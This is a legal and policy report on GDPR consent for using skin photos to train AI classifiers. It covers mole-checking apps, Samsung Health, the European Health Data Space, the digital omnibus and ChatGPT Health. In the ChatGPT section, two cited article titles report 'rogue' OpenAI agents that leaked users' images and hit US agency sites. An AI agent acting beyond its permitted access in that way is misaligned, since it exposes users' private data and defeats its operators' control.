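Google lets users control many of these uses through account settings. Under the GDPR, however, leaving a setting switched on is not always consent. A company that relies on consent to use special category data, which include data about health, must meet a higher standard and get explicit consent. Whether a skin photo falls under that rule depends on what someone could learn from it.

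### When a skin photo counts as health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines health data as personal data related to someone's physical or mental health that reveal information about their health status. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2024) read this definition broadly in a case about a German pharmacy, Lindenapotheke. Its owner sold pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon, and a competing pharmacist sued to stop the sales until customers could consent to the use of their health data. Some of the medicines needed no prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for someone else. The German judges therefore asked the CJEU whether a customer's name, address and order for such a medicine were health data.

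The Court held that the data customers enter when ordering medicines online are health data. Data qualify if someone could use them to work out information about a person's health by "collation or deduction", for example by linking a named customer to the condition a medicine treats. The seller need not be trying to learn about the customer's health, and the conclusion need not be correct. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had taken the opposite view. In its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the Court said that the pharmacy must explain clearly what it will do with the data and ask for explicit consent.

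A photo uploaded to a mole-checking app is more clearly health data than an order for tablets. The user sends it because she fears cancer, the app links it to her account, and the picture may show the disease itself. The app's result is also health data, even if it is reassuring, because good health is a health status.

The ruling's reach beyond skin apps is less clear, because the Court was dealing with pharmacy orders and did not discuss photos. Read literally, the ruling could make a holiday selfie health data if the person in it has acne. This uncertainty offers little help to a developer that asks people for pictures of their skin problems.

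A face photo can also be biometric data, but the definition is narrower than for health data. Article 4(14) covers data that result from specific technical processing of someone's features and that allow or confirm unique identification. Article 9 gives these data extra protection only if the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and the GDPR's preamble states that an ordinary photograph does not automatically qualify. An acne app that counts spots on a selfie does not identify anyone. If it also measured the face to recognise the user at login, it would be processing biometric data. The selfie would be health data in either case, but the developer would need separate consent for the face recognition.

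Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, and care under a contract with a health professional is another. A company can process ordinary personal data if it needs the data to fulfil its contract with the user, but Article 9 contains no such exception. An app with no clinician will therefore usually need explicit consent even for the analysis the user requested.

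### Testing one button against the rules

Suppose a mole-checking app shows new users a link to a long privacy policy and a single button labelled "I accept the privacy policy". The policy allows the developer to use photos for diagnosis, for training its classifier and for marketing.

Articles 4(11), 7 and 9(2)(a) of the GDPR set out what valid consent requires. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains these requirements in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020). The guidelines do not bind courts, but they come from the regulators who enforce the GDPR.

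The button's most serious fault is that nobody can use the app without agreeing to everything. Consent must be freely given, so the user has to be able to refuse without suffering for it. Article 7(4) targets companies that provide a service only to people who accept uses of their data that the service does not need. The EDPB presumes that such consent is not free and expects exceptions to be very rare. One of its examples is a photo-editing app that requires users to accept location tracking and behavioural advertising, neither of which it needs to edit a photo.

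The developer can insist on consent to diagnosis, because no app can assess a mole without using the photo. Training is harder to defend as necessary, even though the developer would have no classifier without earlier users' photos, because the EDPB interprets necessity strictly and looks for a direct link to the contract with each individual user. A user gets the same result today whether or not her photo later goes into a training set. The developer also can't justify requiring consent to training by pointing to competitors' apps, because the EDPB does not accept that a rival's service makes consent freely given. It could, however, offer its own version without training, as long as the two versions were genuinely equivalent.

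Consent must also be specific. The developer must decide on its purposes before asking and let the user choose between them. The EDPB considers phrases such as "future research" usually too vague unless the company adds detail. The specificity requirement is meant to stop a company from gradually finding new uses for old data. For instance, consent to train a melanoma classifier would not cover a model that estimates people's age from their skin.

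Consent is informed only if the user knows at least who the controller is, what each use is for, what data it involves and that she can withdraw consent. Where relevant, she must also know about automated decisions and the risks of sending data to countries with weaker protection. This information must be in plain language and separate from other terms, so a link to a long policy is not enough. The developer can put further details on a second screen, but should keep its name and purposes on the first.

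A consent request must name any other controller that wants to rely on the user's consent, but it need not name a processor. An app could therefore send every selfie to OpenAI as its processor without mentioning OpenAI on the consent screen, although it would still have to disclose its recipients elsewhere, at least by category. If OpenAI wanted to rely on that consent to train its own models, the developer would have to name OpenAI in the request.

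Tapping a button is at least an action, whereas silence, a pre-ticked box or continuing to use a service does not count as unambiguous consent. A gesture can signal consent if the screen clearly explains what it means, and the EDPB gives the example of turning a phone in a figure of eight. But the EDPB does not allow a company to obtain consent through the same action by which the user accepts its general terms. SkinVision's clause that treats an upload as consent to research has a similar weakness, because anyone who wants a mole checked has to agree to the research as well.

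Because the photo is health data, the user must also make an express statement of consent, though she does not have to sign anything. According to the EDPB, Yes and No boxes beside "I, hereby, consent to the processing of my data" can be enough. The wording "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" is not enough, because people can understand that something will happen without agreeing to it. "I accept the privacy policy" is closer to the second wording, and it mentions neither photos nor health.

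If a user disputes her consent, the developer has to prove it. A record that she tapped a button on 3 March is of little use unless the developer also kept a copy of what she saw on the screen that day. According to the EDPB, pointing out that the website was correctly set up is not enough. But the developer should not collect more personal data than it needs for this proof.

Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The EDPB describes a music festival that obtains consent to marketing with one click but makes people phone a call centre during office hours to withdraw it. This breaks the rule even though the call is free. The invented app would also break it if users could consent with a single tap but had to write an email to withdraw.

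Withdrawing consent does not make earlier use of the photo unlawful if the consent was valid. But the developer must stop the use the user had consented to, and must delete the photo unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. It can't quietly switch to a new ground to continue that use. Withdrawal is harder to carry out once the developer has trained a model on the photo.

The developer relied on the same faulty button for diagnosis as for training and marketing, so it probably has no valid consent for the app's main function either. In the EDPB's view, a company that never had valid consent must delete the data it collected on that basis.

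### The same app with separate choices

The developer, called Example Skin here, could fix most of this with one short screen before the first upload. Each statement on it would have Yes and No options, with neither preselected.

| Use | Statement on the screen | If the user chooses No |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | "I consent to Example Skin using my photos and health answers to check my skin for signs of cancer." | The app cannot check the photo. |
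| Training | "I consent to Example Skin keeping copies of my photos and results for five years to train its skin cancer classifier. Staff may look at them." | The check goes ahead as usual. |
| Marketing | "I consent to Example Skin using my results to choose skincare offers and email them to me." | The user gets no such emails. |

Below the statements, the app would tell users that they can change each answer at any time in the settings, which would show the same three choices.

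A user who refuses to let her photos be used for training must still get the same check at the same speed and price. She must also get any photo history, reminders or dermatologist's review that other users get. To provide the history, Example Skin has to store her photos, but it must keep them out of its training collection. It could also offer a one-off check without storage, since some people won't want the app to keep their photos.

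The EDPB allows some incentives. For example, it accepts that a shopper who withdraws consent to personalised discounts goes back to general ones. A small reward for people who contribute photos might therefore be acceptable, though Example Skin would have to show that they still chose freely. Charging people much more if they refuse would be harder to defend, because the EDPB lists substantial extra costs among the consequences that make consent invalid.

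Answering three questions also takes more effort than answering one. The EDPB acknowledges that people stop reading consent requests when they see too many, and expects companies to address this. Example Skin could ask about training after the user gets the result and is no longer in a hurry to get past the screen, though this would be poor timing if the result was alarming.

### Samsung's warning to users who changed their minds

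In July 2026, Samsung faced complaints that users of Samsung Health, its fitness and medical records app, could not refuse AI training on their data without losing their records. The complaints concerned health data in general rather than skin photos.

Samsung's health app began asking users to consent to the use of their health data for "AI training and modelling". Simons (2026), in *Samsung will kill your health data if you don't consent*, reported that the request covered activity, sleep, medication, menstrual cycles and medical records, including diagnoses, and allowed for human review. SamMobile (2026) found that users who agreed and later tried to switch the setting off got a warning. According to the warning text in Stuff's *Samsung won't delete your health data after all* (2026), syncing with their Samsung account would stop, and Samsung would delete their health data except where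 the law required the company to keep it.

The early reports that treated this as a real penalty for refusing were based on the warning and did not describe anyone who had lost data. On 14 July, Samsung explained in the app that only data it had "separately collected" for AI development would disappear, according to the notice quoted in Android Authority's *Samsung Health won't actually delete your data if you opt out* (2026). In *Samsung clarifies what happens to your data*, Mishra (2026) tested the setting and found that syncing continued after withdrawal. Samsung also stated that existing records would remain available, according to TechRepublic's *Samsung Says Health AI Opt-Out Will Not Delete User Records*. Samsung promised clearer wording, but Hawkins (2026) noted in *Here's What Happens If You Don't Consent* that the original warning was still in the app on 18 July.

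Samsung has a help page for people whose data stopped syncing after an update. It attributes the problem to missing "required permissions" and lists the AI training consent among the switches to check. Samsung tells users to turn on the ones they want, so the list may just be the whole privacy menu. But someone trying to fix syncing could easily conclude that they had to agree to training.

If the warning had been accurate, the consent would probably have been invalid in the European Union, because Samsung does not need to train a model on someone's sleep data to copy the data to her new phone. The EDPB gives a very similar example, in which a lifestyle app asks for access to a movement sensor it does not need and then works less well after the user withdraws consent. It concludes that the consent was never valid.

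Samsung says users can refuse without losing anything they use, which is a good argument that their consent is free. Deleting the separate AI data is also what the GDPR normally requires after users withdraw consent. Because the warning appeared only when people tried to switch training off, Samsung can argue that it did not pressure anyone into agreeing in the first place.

That argument does not help with people who left training on because of the warning. They had to rely on what they read on the screen, and years of health records are a lot to lose. The EDPB requires companies to let people withdraw consent without detriment, and it counts deception as a form of detriment. Samsung may only have made a drafting mistake, but the effect on a worried user would have been the same. The safest remedy would be to ask everyone who saw the warning for consent again, and to stop using their data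 for training until they answer.

It is also doubtful that users fully understood what they were agreeing to. Samsung's stated purpose included "algorithms to analyze health conditions and our AI features", which could cover a wide range of models. Neither Simons nor Hawkins could establish whether Samsung would unlink the data from the user.

### Photos of children and other people

Many people with acne are teenagers, so the developer of a skin app can't assume that all its users are adults. If an online service aimed directly at children relies on consent, Article 8 of the GDPR lets a child consent from the age of 16. Member states may lower that age to 13. For younger children, a parent must give or authorise consent. A developer can avoid this rule by restricting its app to adults, but the EDPB also looks at the content and the marketing, so a developer that set its acne app's adverts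 in a school corridor would have trouble claiming that the app was only for adults.

The developer must make reasonable efforts, in proportion to the risk, to check the child's age and the parent's authority. A year of birth or an email to a parent may be enough for a low-risk service. For riskier ones, the EDPB suggests stronger proof, such as a one-cent transfer from the parent's bank account. An app that keeps photos of children's skin probably belongs in the riskier group.

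Parents usually upload photos of a baby's rash from their own account and consent on the child's behalf. The photo may still be in a training collection when the child is old enough to decide. Under the EDPB's guidance, the parent's consent remains valid unless the child changes or withdraws it, and the company must inform the child of that right. A developer that trained on the photo might therefore have to find the child more than a decade later, using only the parent's old email address.

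*Patients' Experiences and Attitudes of Using a Secure Mobile Phone App* cites a survey in a French dermatology clinic in which 89% of parents and 80% of adult patients thought medical photography required written consent.

Adults also photograph one another, since few people can get a clear picture of their own back. If a man uploads a photo of his wife's mole, the health information is hers, and he can't give explicit consent for her. In Lindenapotheke, the CJEU recognised that a pharmacy order could reveal a family member's health and gave that information the same protection, but did not explain how the pharmacy should obtain the relative's consent. A skin app could ask whose skin is in the photo and exclude photos of other people from training.

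Without that question, the app may record the wife's suspicious mole as her husband's. The record would be wrong but would still be health data about him, because the Court held that the protection does not depend on accuracy.

### What people understand when they agree

A well-designed consent screen does little for people who don't understand it. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (Ma, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on ways to help people understand a privacy policy, such as slowing them down or explaining important terms. Participants then took a quiz with a pass mark of 80%. A slide recap worked best, but only 41.7% of that group passed on their first attempt.

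In three versions of the experiment, people who failed had to review the policy and take the quiz again, and 66.4% of them improved. In the versions that let people continue whatever their score, 97.3% of those below the pass mark still consented. People in an experiment have less at stake than someone about to upload a photo of a groin rash, so they may agree more readily. Even so, a developer can't assume from a high consent rate that users understood the request.

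The legal test is mainly whether the company informed the user clearly, so her misunderstanding does not automatically make her consent invalid. But the EDPB suggests that companies test their wording on a panel of users and revise it until the panel understands it. A skin app could easily check this understanding with a short quiz about AI training.

*(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026) distinguishes users who skip privacy information from users with limited literacy, who often cannot read a screen full of text. Longer written explanations would be even harder for the second group. The GDPR does not require consent requests to be in writing, so a skin app could read each choice aloud or explain it in a short video.

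Developers may see little commercial reason to show a consent screen at launch. Myers and colleagues compared health apps with and without one and found no significant relationship between having the screen and user ratings.

### Whom people would trust with a photo

*Survey assesses perspectives on patient image use in dermatology* (Gotkine, 2024) describes a survey of 1,316 American adults. Of these, 88.6% wanted to be asked before someone used a photo that could not identify them, and 97.7% wanted this for a photo that could. Asking may also benefit the clinic, because 56.3% said it would increase their trust in the quality of their care.

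In the same survey, 54.6% of respondents were comfortable with the use of their clinical images to train AI, compared with 62.0% for teaching and 45.3% for publication in a journal. Identifiability made a much bigger difference. While 84.9% were comfortable with the use of non-identifiable images, only 21.1% were comfortable with the use of identifiable ones. Whole-face acne selfies are identifiable, so most people would rather not let a developer train on them.

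*Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 199 completed surveys from patients and research volunteers in the United States. Of the respondents, 64.3% were comfortable with their medical information being used to build AI tools, but 91% wanted to know about it and 83.4% thought they should be compensated. The sample was small and well educated, but these views matter because developers need more photos of darker skin.

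People are more willing to share photos when they can see a benefit to their own care. In *Patients’ perspectives on smartphone-based clinical photography in resource-constrained settings*, 53.5% of patients would allow identifiable photos to be used for a second opinion, compared with 17.4% for commercial use or advertising. If an app has one "accept" button for both diagnosis and marketing, patients can't agree to the kind of use they accept most readily without also agreeing to one that few of them want.

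People's willingness to share health data also depends on who receives it. Kühnel and Wilke (2025), in *Health data sharing in Germany*, surveyed 1,004 people by phone about sharing anonymous health data for medical research. About 57% would share it with health insurers, 43% with public research institutions and 29% with private ones. Two thirds would not share it with technology companies such as Google or Apple. The question did not cover photos, and people might well be less willing to give a skin app identifiable pictures for product development.

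Trust in the institution that develops the AI also affects willingness to share skin images, according to *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Telemedicine in Dermatology*, a review by McRae, Zhang and colleagues (2025). The evidence comes from a forum of only 39 people who had taken part in studies of whole-body skin imaging. The limbic reported that all of them accepted storing non-identifiable images in medical records, but some objected to sharing the same images with overseas research institutes or a public database.

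These surveys can't predict how many users would consent to training in a real app. Few of the people who clicked on Google's SCIN adverts went on to contribute photos, which took several steps. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, agreeing took very little effort, and almost everyone who failed the quiz still consented. A developer can probably raise or lower its consent rate a good deal by redesigning the consent screen, without changing anyone's opinion about AI training.

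Some of what people want is also hard to combine. In the German survey, 79% considered complete anonymisation important, and 76% wanted to hear about any undetected disease. Once a developer has removed every link between a photo and its owner, nobody can warn the owner if a better model later finds a melanoma in it.

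## When can photos be used for training without new consent?

The GDPR leaves some room for a developer to train on photos it already holds, even if it never asked users about training or asked with a faulty consent button. There is much less room for health data than for most other data.

### Purpose limitation and the two locks

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Lawyers call this purpose limitation. Under Article 6(4), a company judging whether a new use is compatible must consider how closely that use is linked to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

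For a mole photo, some of these factors support reuse and others weigh against it. Training a mole classifier is closely linked to checking moles, and the user may never notice any effect. But the photo is sensitive, and the user sent it to get an answer, not to help build a product. A developer that obtained the photo by consent can't use the test to extend that consent to training. The EDPB expects it to ask for new consent unless another legal ground fits the new use better.

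Even if training is compatible with the original purpose, the company must meet two legal requirements to use health data. Article 6 requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent, a contract, a legal obligation or the company's legitimate interests. Article 9 also bans the use of health data unless an exception applies.

Legitimate interests appeal to AI developers because this legal basis does not require consent. The company needs a lawful aim, must show that it needs the data to achieve it, and must weigh that aim against the interests of the people concerned. A skin app could make a decent case, since a better classifier might catch more cancers and users could object to the use of their photos. But this would satisfy only Article 6, because legitimate interests are not among the exceptions in Article 9. The exception for health care is unlikely to help either,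 because training a model on users' past photos does not treat those users.

Skin Analytics followed this structure in the November 2025 version of its privacy policy. It relied on legitimate interests to contact patients about the service and to analyse what its clients buy. It cited both Article 6 and Article 9 for the separate consent it requests for training. It also promised to seek consent for any new purpose incompatible with the original one.

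### When training counts as research

Scientific research is a more promising route. Article 5 treats it as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards, and Article 9(2)(j) contains an exception for it. That exception applies only if an EU or national law allows the research and protects the people whose data it uses, so the answer depends on the country.

Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on health data without consent if the researchers need the data and their interests considerably outweigh those of the people concerned. Dutch law is stricter and allows it only if the research serves the public interest and asking for explicit consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In Ireland, explicit consent is the normal safeguard for health research, and researchers who want to do without it must convince a national committee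 that the public interest significantly outweighs the need for consent. British law does not require consent, but the research must be in the public interest.

SkinVision would find it hard to meet the Dutch condition, because it can ask every current user for consent in the app. A hospital has a much better case if its records are fifteen years old and the patients have moved or died.

The developer must also show that its work is research, which the EDPB takes to mean a project that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. Companies can do research in this sense. A study of why a classifier misses melanomas on the soles of the feet would probably qualify if it had a protocol and an ethics review. Routine retraining of a commercial app probably would not, even if the calculations were identical.

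In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a definition of scientific research for the GDPR. The EU governments' first draft appeared to remove the definition, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi welcomed the removal.

### Monitoring a device and improving it

Medical device law gives developers another reason to use photos without asking for new consent. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires manufacturers to collect and analyse information about a device's safety and performance throughout its lifetime. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within two if there is a serious threat to public health. These duties provide a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 9(2)(i) provides the exception to the GDPR's ban on processing health data, because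 it covers laws that ensure the quality and safety of medical devices.

Suppose an app rates a mole as low risk, but a surgeon later removes it and the laboratory finds a melanoma. The developer may then measure how well the classifier works without changing it. It may retrieve the photo, check whether it was blurred and run it through the classifier again. It may also look for similar moles with the same low score and estimate how many cancers the classifier misses.

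The law is less clear if the developer wants to train on the photo. Under Article 83 of the device regulation, makers should use monitoring data to identify ways of improving a device, and other provisions require them to correct an unsafe one. A developer could therefore argue that retraining on photos of the missed melanomas is a way to correct the device. That argument is reasonable for a small set of photos that reveal a dangerous fault, if the developer could not fix it with photos from people who consented. It is a poor argument for keeping everyone's photos in case they prove useful, and it does not justify using photos to develop a new acne product. A developer could test its reasoning by asking whether it would still need the photo if it never planned to release another version.

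Of the 38 AI skin cancer apps that Sangers and colleagues assessed in 2026, only three (8%) publicly described monitoring after the product was cleared for sale, according to Dermatology Times. A developer that avoids device law by calling its product a wellness app can't use that law's monitoring duty as a reason to keep photos.

### The European Health Data Space

From 2029, the EU's European Health Data Space Regulation (2025/327) may allow a company to train on photos from apps it has no connection to. The regulation requires organisations that hold health data to make them available to others for approved purposes. Its list of data includes hospital records, medical registries, and data from medical devices and wellness apps. It does not mention skin photos, but an acne diary would probably count as a wellness app, and a mole checker sold as a medical device would come under the device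 categories.

Many skin app makers may be exempt from this duty because the regulation excludes microenterprises, which the EU usually defines as businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Member states can remove the exemption. They can also add stricter safeguards for wellness app data, so the same acne diary might be easier to obtain in one country than in another.

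A company that wanted 50,000 mole photos would apply for a permit from a health data access body, a public authority that each member state must designate by 26 March 2027. It would have to describe the photos, the purpose, the expected benefit and its precautions against misuse. Training, testing and evaluating algorithms is allowed only as part of research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and that aims to benefit users such as patients and doctors. If the company wanted pseudonymised photos, it would have to explain why anonymous ones would not be enough.

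The access body normally has three months to decide and can take three more. If it grants a permit, it collects the photos from the organisations that hold them. Only people named in the permit can work with the photos, and only inside a secure computing environment. The company does not get its own copy. A permit can last up to ten years and be extended once, by up to ten more. The data must be deleted from the secure environment within six months of the permit expiring.

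The company still needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR, and the access body must check that it has one. The new regulation is meant to provide the exception that Article 9 requires for processing health data. Legitimate interests, which cannot by themselves justify training on health data, could therefore be enough for a company with a permit. The permit system covers access to other organisations' data, so it does not help a developer that wants to train on photos it already holds.

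People can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. But an opt-out does not affect permits granted earlier, which could run for years. It also works only if the organisation can identify the person's photos, and the European Union does not require organisations to keep identifying details just for this purpose. A member state may let public health bodies use the data of people who have opted out, under strict conditions.

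The opt-out is separate from any choice in an app. A user who refuses to let a mole checker train on her photos has refused only that developer's use. As the regulation is written, she would apparently also need to use the national opt-out to keep other companies from getting the photos under a permit, and many people won't realise this.

Permit holders may not use the data for advertising or marketing, or to set someone's insurance premium. These bans apply to data obtained through the permit, not to photos that an app developer collected from its own users.

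The regulation entered into force in March 2025. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* lists 26 March 2027 as its general date of application, with further parts applying from 26 March 2029. The duty to share most kinds of data, including data from apps and devices, applies from the 2029 date, and genetic and clinical trial data follow in 2031. The regulation does not apply in the United Kingdom.

### What the digital omnibus would change

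The Commission also wants to change the GDPR itself. Its proposal is part of the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, and was published on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A Council of the EU paper lists two separate changes for AI. One would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The other would add an exception to Article 9's ban on processing sensitive data.

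EU governments agreed on their version on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Companies could use personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interests, but would still have to weigh those interests against people's rights and let people object, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). The exception for sensitive data is much narrower and covers health data only if they end up in a training set incidentally, not if a company collects them on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

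A mole-checking app asks users for photos of moles, so its developer can hardly call those photos incidental. Even if the governments' text became law unchanged, the developer would need explicit consent or another exception to train on them. The text would help a company more if it trains a general model on a huge mixed collection in which a few pictures happen to show rashes.

The campaign group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026), argues that the text would let companies use almost any personal data for AI. It correctly points out that the right to object, which the governments present as a safeguard, already exists. But its broader warning doesn't fit skin photos well, because of the separate limit on health data. noyb also writes that Germany supported the text, whereas Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports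 that Germany voted against it, along with Austria and Estonia. Latvia objected to the sensitive-data exception for a different reason, warning in comments to the Council of the EU that a special rule for a single technology could undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies.

KIberblick describes a less prominent change that may matter more to skin apps, a new article under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. Even so, if SkinVision gave a research institution close-ups of moles labelled only with codes, the institution might use the new article to argue that the GDPR did not apply to its training. SkinVision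 would still need a legal ground for handing the photos over, and the argument would be much weaker for whole-face selfies.

None of these GDPR changes is law yet. In June 2026, two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft that largely preserved the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political groups were still far apart in early October. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament can't start negotiating with the governments and the Commission until it has done so.

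### Does asking for consent leave some people out?

One argument for wider reuse of photos is that existing collections contain few pictures of darker skin, as did Google's early training data. A classifier trained on so few examples may miss disease in people with darker skin. According to Dermatology Times, the developers of only 21% of the 38 apps in the 2026 review described including diverse skin tones in their training data, and the developers of 13% addressed whether the app worked equally well for different patient groups and devices.

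Asking for consent can worsen the imbalance in skin tones if some groups agree less often than others. Suppose an app has 10,000 users who have each uploaded one photo, and 20% of them have darker skin. If 30% of the 8,000 lighter-skinned users and 15% of the 2,000 darker-skinned users agree to training, the developer gets 2,400 photos of lighter skin and 300 of darker skin. Photos of darker skin then make up about 11% of the training data, down from 20% of the uploads.

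In general, if p is the darker-skinned share of users, d their consent rate and l the consent rate of everyone else, then:

darker share of training set = pd / (pd + (1 − p)l)

The two consent rates affect the share of photos showing darker skin only through their ratio. If both rates doubled, to 60% and 30%, the share would still be 11%, although the developer would have 600 photos of darker skin instead of 300. A more persuasive consent screen would therefore not correct the imbalance unless it raised consent proportionally more among darker-skinned users.

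The table compares this with some alternatives, again using invented numbers.

| Approach | Photos of lighter skin | Photos of darker skin | Darker share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every photo | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20% |
| Ask for consent (30% and 15% agree) | 2,400 | 300 | 11% |
| Pay everyone who agrees (45% and 30% agree) | 3,600 | 600 | 14% |
| Ask for consent and recruit 300 more darker-skinned people | 2,400 | 600 | 20% |
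| Let users opt out (5% and 10% do) | 7,600 | 1,800 | 19% |

The example shows only that opt-in bias can be large. Most of the Black, Latinx, Indigenous and Asian people surveyed by Rinderknecht and colleagues were comfortable with AI tools built from their medical information, so a low consent rate in a real app might reflect how the developer asked, or how much people trusted the developer, more than their views on AI.

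Using every photo would help, but it still wouldn't provide enough melanomas on darker skin to train a classifier well. If one photo in 100 showed a confirmed melanoma, the 2,000 photos of darker skin would include only 20, and the 300 from people who consented would include three. The real numbers would probably be lower, because melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin. The app would also have no photos from people who never downloaded it, whatever the rules on consent.

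Another objection is that ending consent to help darker-skinned patients would be unfair to them, because it would take a choice away from the people these products already serve worst. They might get a better classifier in return, but the developer would decide whether to build one, and patients would have no say in what else the developer did with their photos.

A developer could first try to correct the balance without new photos. If it counted each photo of darker skin twice during training, they would make up 20% of the total. But the model would still train on only 300 different photos of darker skin, and might learn the quirks of those photos instead of what disease looks like on darker skin.

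Paying users to consent brings in new photos, and most of the people Rinderknecht and colleagues surveyed favoured payment. In the example, paying everyone raises both consent rates by 15 percentage points, which doubles the number of photos of darker skin but raises their share to only 14%. At €20 per person, this would cost €84,000. Paying only darker-skinned users would be cheaper, but the developer would have to sort its users by skin colour and might face complaints of discrimination. A large payment could also make consent less free for people who badly need the money.

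Targeted recruitment looks better, and it lets everyone keep the right to refuse. In the example, 300 extra volunteers restore the original share. The developer can look for them in clinics where doctors have already confirmed the diagnosis, and it could concentrate on rare cancers that its app's users would almost never photograph. Recruitment costs money and takes time, and clinic photos may look different from those people take at home, so the developer would probably still need some home photos. Google's SCIN project has shown that a company can recruit volunteers for those too.

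An opt-out produces far more photos, including 1,800 of darker skin in the example. A skin app cannot adopt one on its own, because the GDPR does not treat silence as consent. The opt-out would need a law that sets out the safeguards, as the European Health Data Space does with its permits, secure environments and ban on advertising. Even then, many of the people counted as willing would not have noticed the choice. Most people in the survey Gotkine described wanted to be asked first.

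Developers in the EU already have a narrower option. The AI half of the omnibus became law in July 2026 as Regulation 2026/1744 (CMS, *Guide on AI Omnibus*, 2026) and entered into force on 27 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended an existing rule for high-risk AI to other AI systems and models. Their developers may now use sensitive data without consent where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The legislators treat this as a substantial public interest, one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR.

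A mole checker's developer could rely on the rule to check whether its classifier misses more cancers on darker skin. It would have to show that alternatives such as synthetic data, anonymous data and, presumably, photos from people who had consented would not work. It would also have to pseudonymise the photos, restrict access to them, not share them with other parties and delete them once it had corrected the bias. A small app that sends its photos to another company's model would struggle to meet these conditions.

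The rule covers correction as well as detection, so it may allow some retraining on the photos. But the developer has to delete the photos when the work is done, so it could not use the rule to build a permanent training collection. An app with only 20 melanomas on darker skin could more realistically use the rule to discover that its classifier performs badly on these patients, warn them, and then recruit volunteers to help fix it.

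## What changes when a chatbot maker receives the photo?

The developer of a mole checker requests skin photos for a known purpose, but a general chatbot company receives them unasked, along with recipes, homework and tax questions, and usually applies the same rules to all of it. Most major chatbot makers train on consumers' conversations by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). A rash photo can therefore become training material because the user didn't opt out.

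### A rash photo in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation

If a man uploads a photo of a groin rash to ChatGPT from a personal account, OpenAI may train on it unless he has turned off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data controls. Constantin (2026) describes this setting in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. OpenAI does not train on photos from business and enterprise accounts, such as one provided by his employer, unless an administrator opts in.

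The setting applies to new conversations, so turning it off a month later does not cover the photo he already uploaded. OpenAI may also train on a conversation if he gives feedback on it, even though he has opted out. For example, he might give an answer a thumbs down because ChatGPT mistook ringworm for eczema.

In a disclosure required by California law, OpenAI states that its training data include images and may include personal information. Its consumer privacy page promises to remove personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". Identifiers in a photo, such as a tattoo beside a rash, are harder to remove than a name typed into a message.

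Opting out of training does not end every secondary use. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI reserves the right to de-identify personal data and analyse them to learn how people use its services. Its count of people who ask ChatGPT about health each week came from a "de-identified analysis of conversations", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). OpenAI also monitors content for fraud, illegal activity and misuse.

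People may see the photo too. OpenAI has said in its help pages that authorised staff and contractors can view conversations to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out of training, improve its models. The training setting therefore affects who may see the photo as well as whether it may be used to train a model.

If the man deletes the conversation, OpenAI says it will erase the chat from its systems within 30 days. But for several months in 2025, a court order in a copyright case brought by The New York Times forced OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

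### What Health promised in January

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space for health questions. Users could upload photos there without connecting any medical records, and OpenAI promised not to train its main models on anything in the space. Someone with a rash only had to start the conversation there for the promise to cover their photo.

ChatGPT could use an ordinary chat, such as one about moving house, to make an answer in Health more relevant, but it could not use information from Health in ordinary chats. For example, a groin rash discussed in Health would not come up when the user later asked for holiday ideas in an ordinary chat. OpenAI also encrypted Health separately and kept advertising out of it.

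OpenAI states several times in *What is ChatGPT Health?* that it does not train on Health chats, files or memories, but in an answer about HIPAA it says only that it does not do so "by default". That phrase normally suggests that a user could switch training on. The inconsistency may have been careless drafting, and it affected few people because OpenAI had opened Health only to a small group from a waiting list.

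### What changed in July

OpenAI dropped most of the separation when it launched Health to American adults on 23 July. People with early access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated space, so the company let ChatGPT use connected health information in any conversation, with the user's permission.

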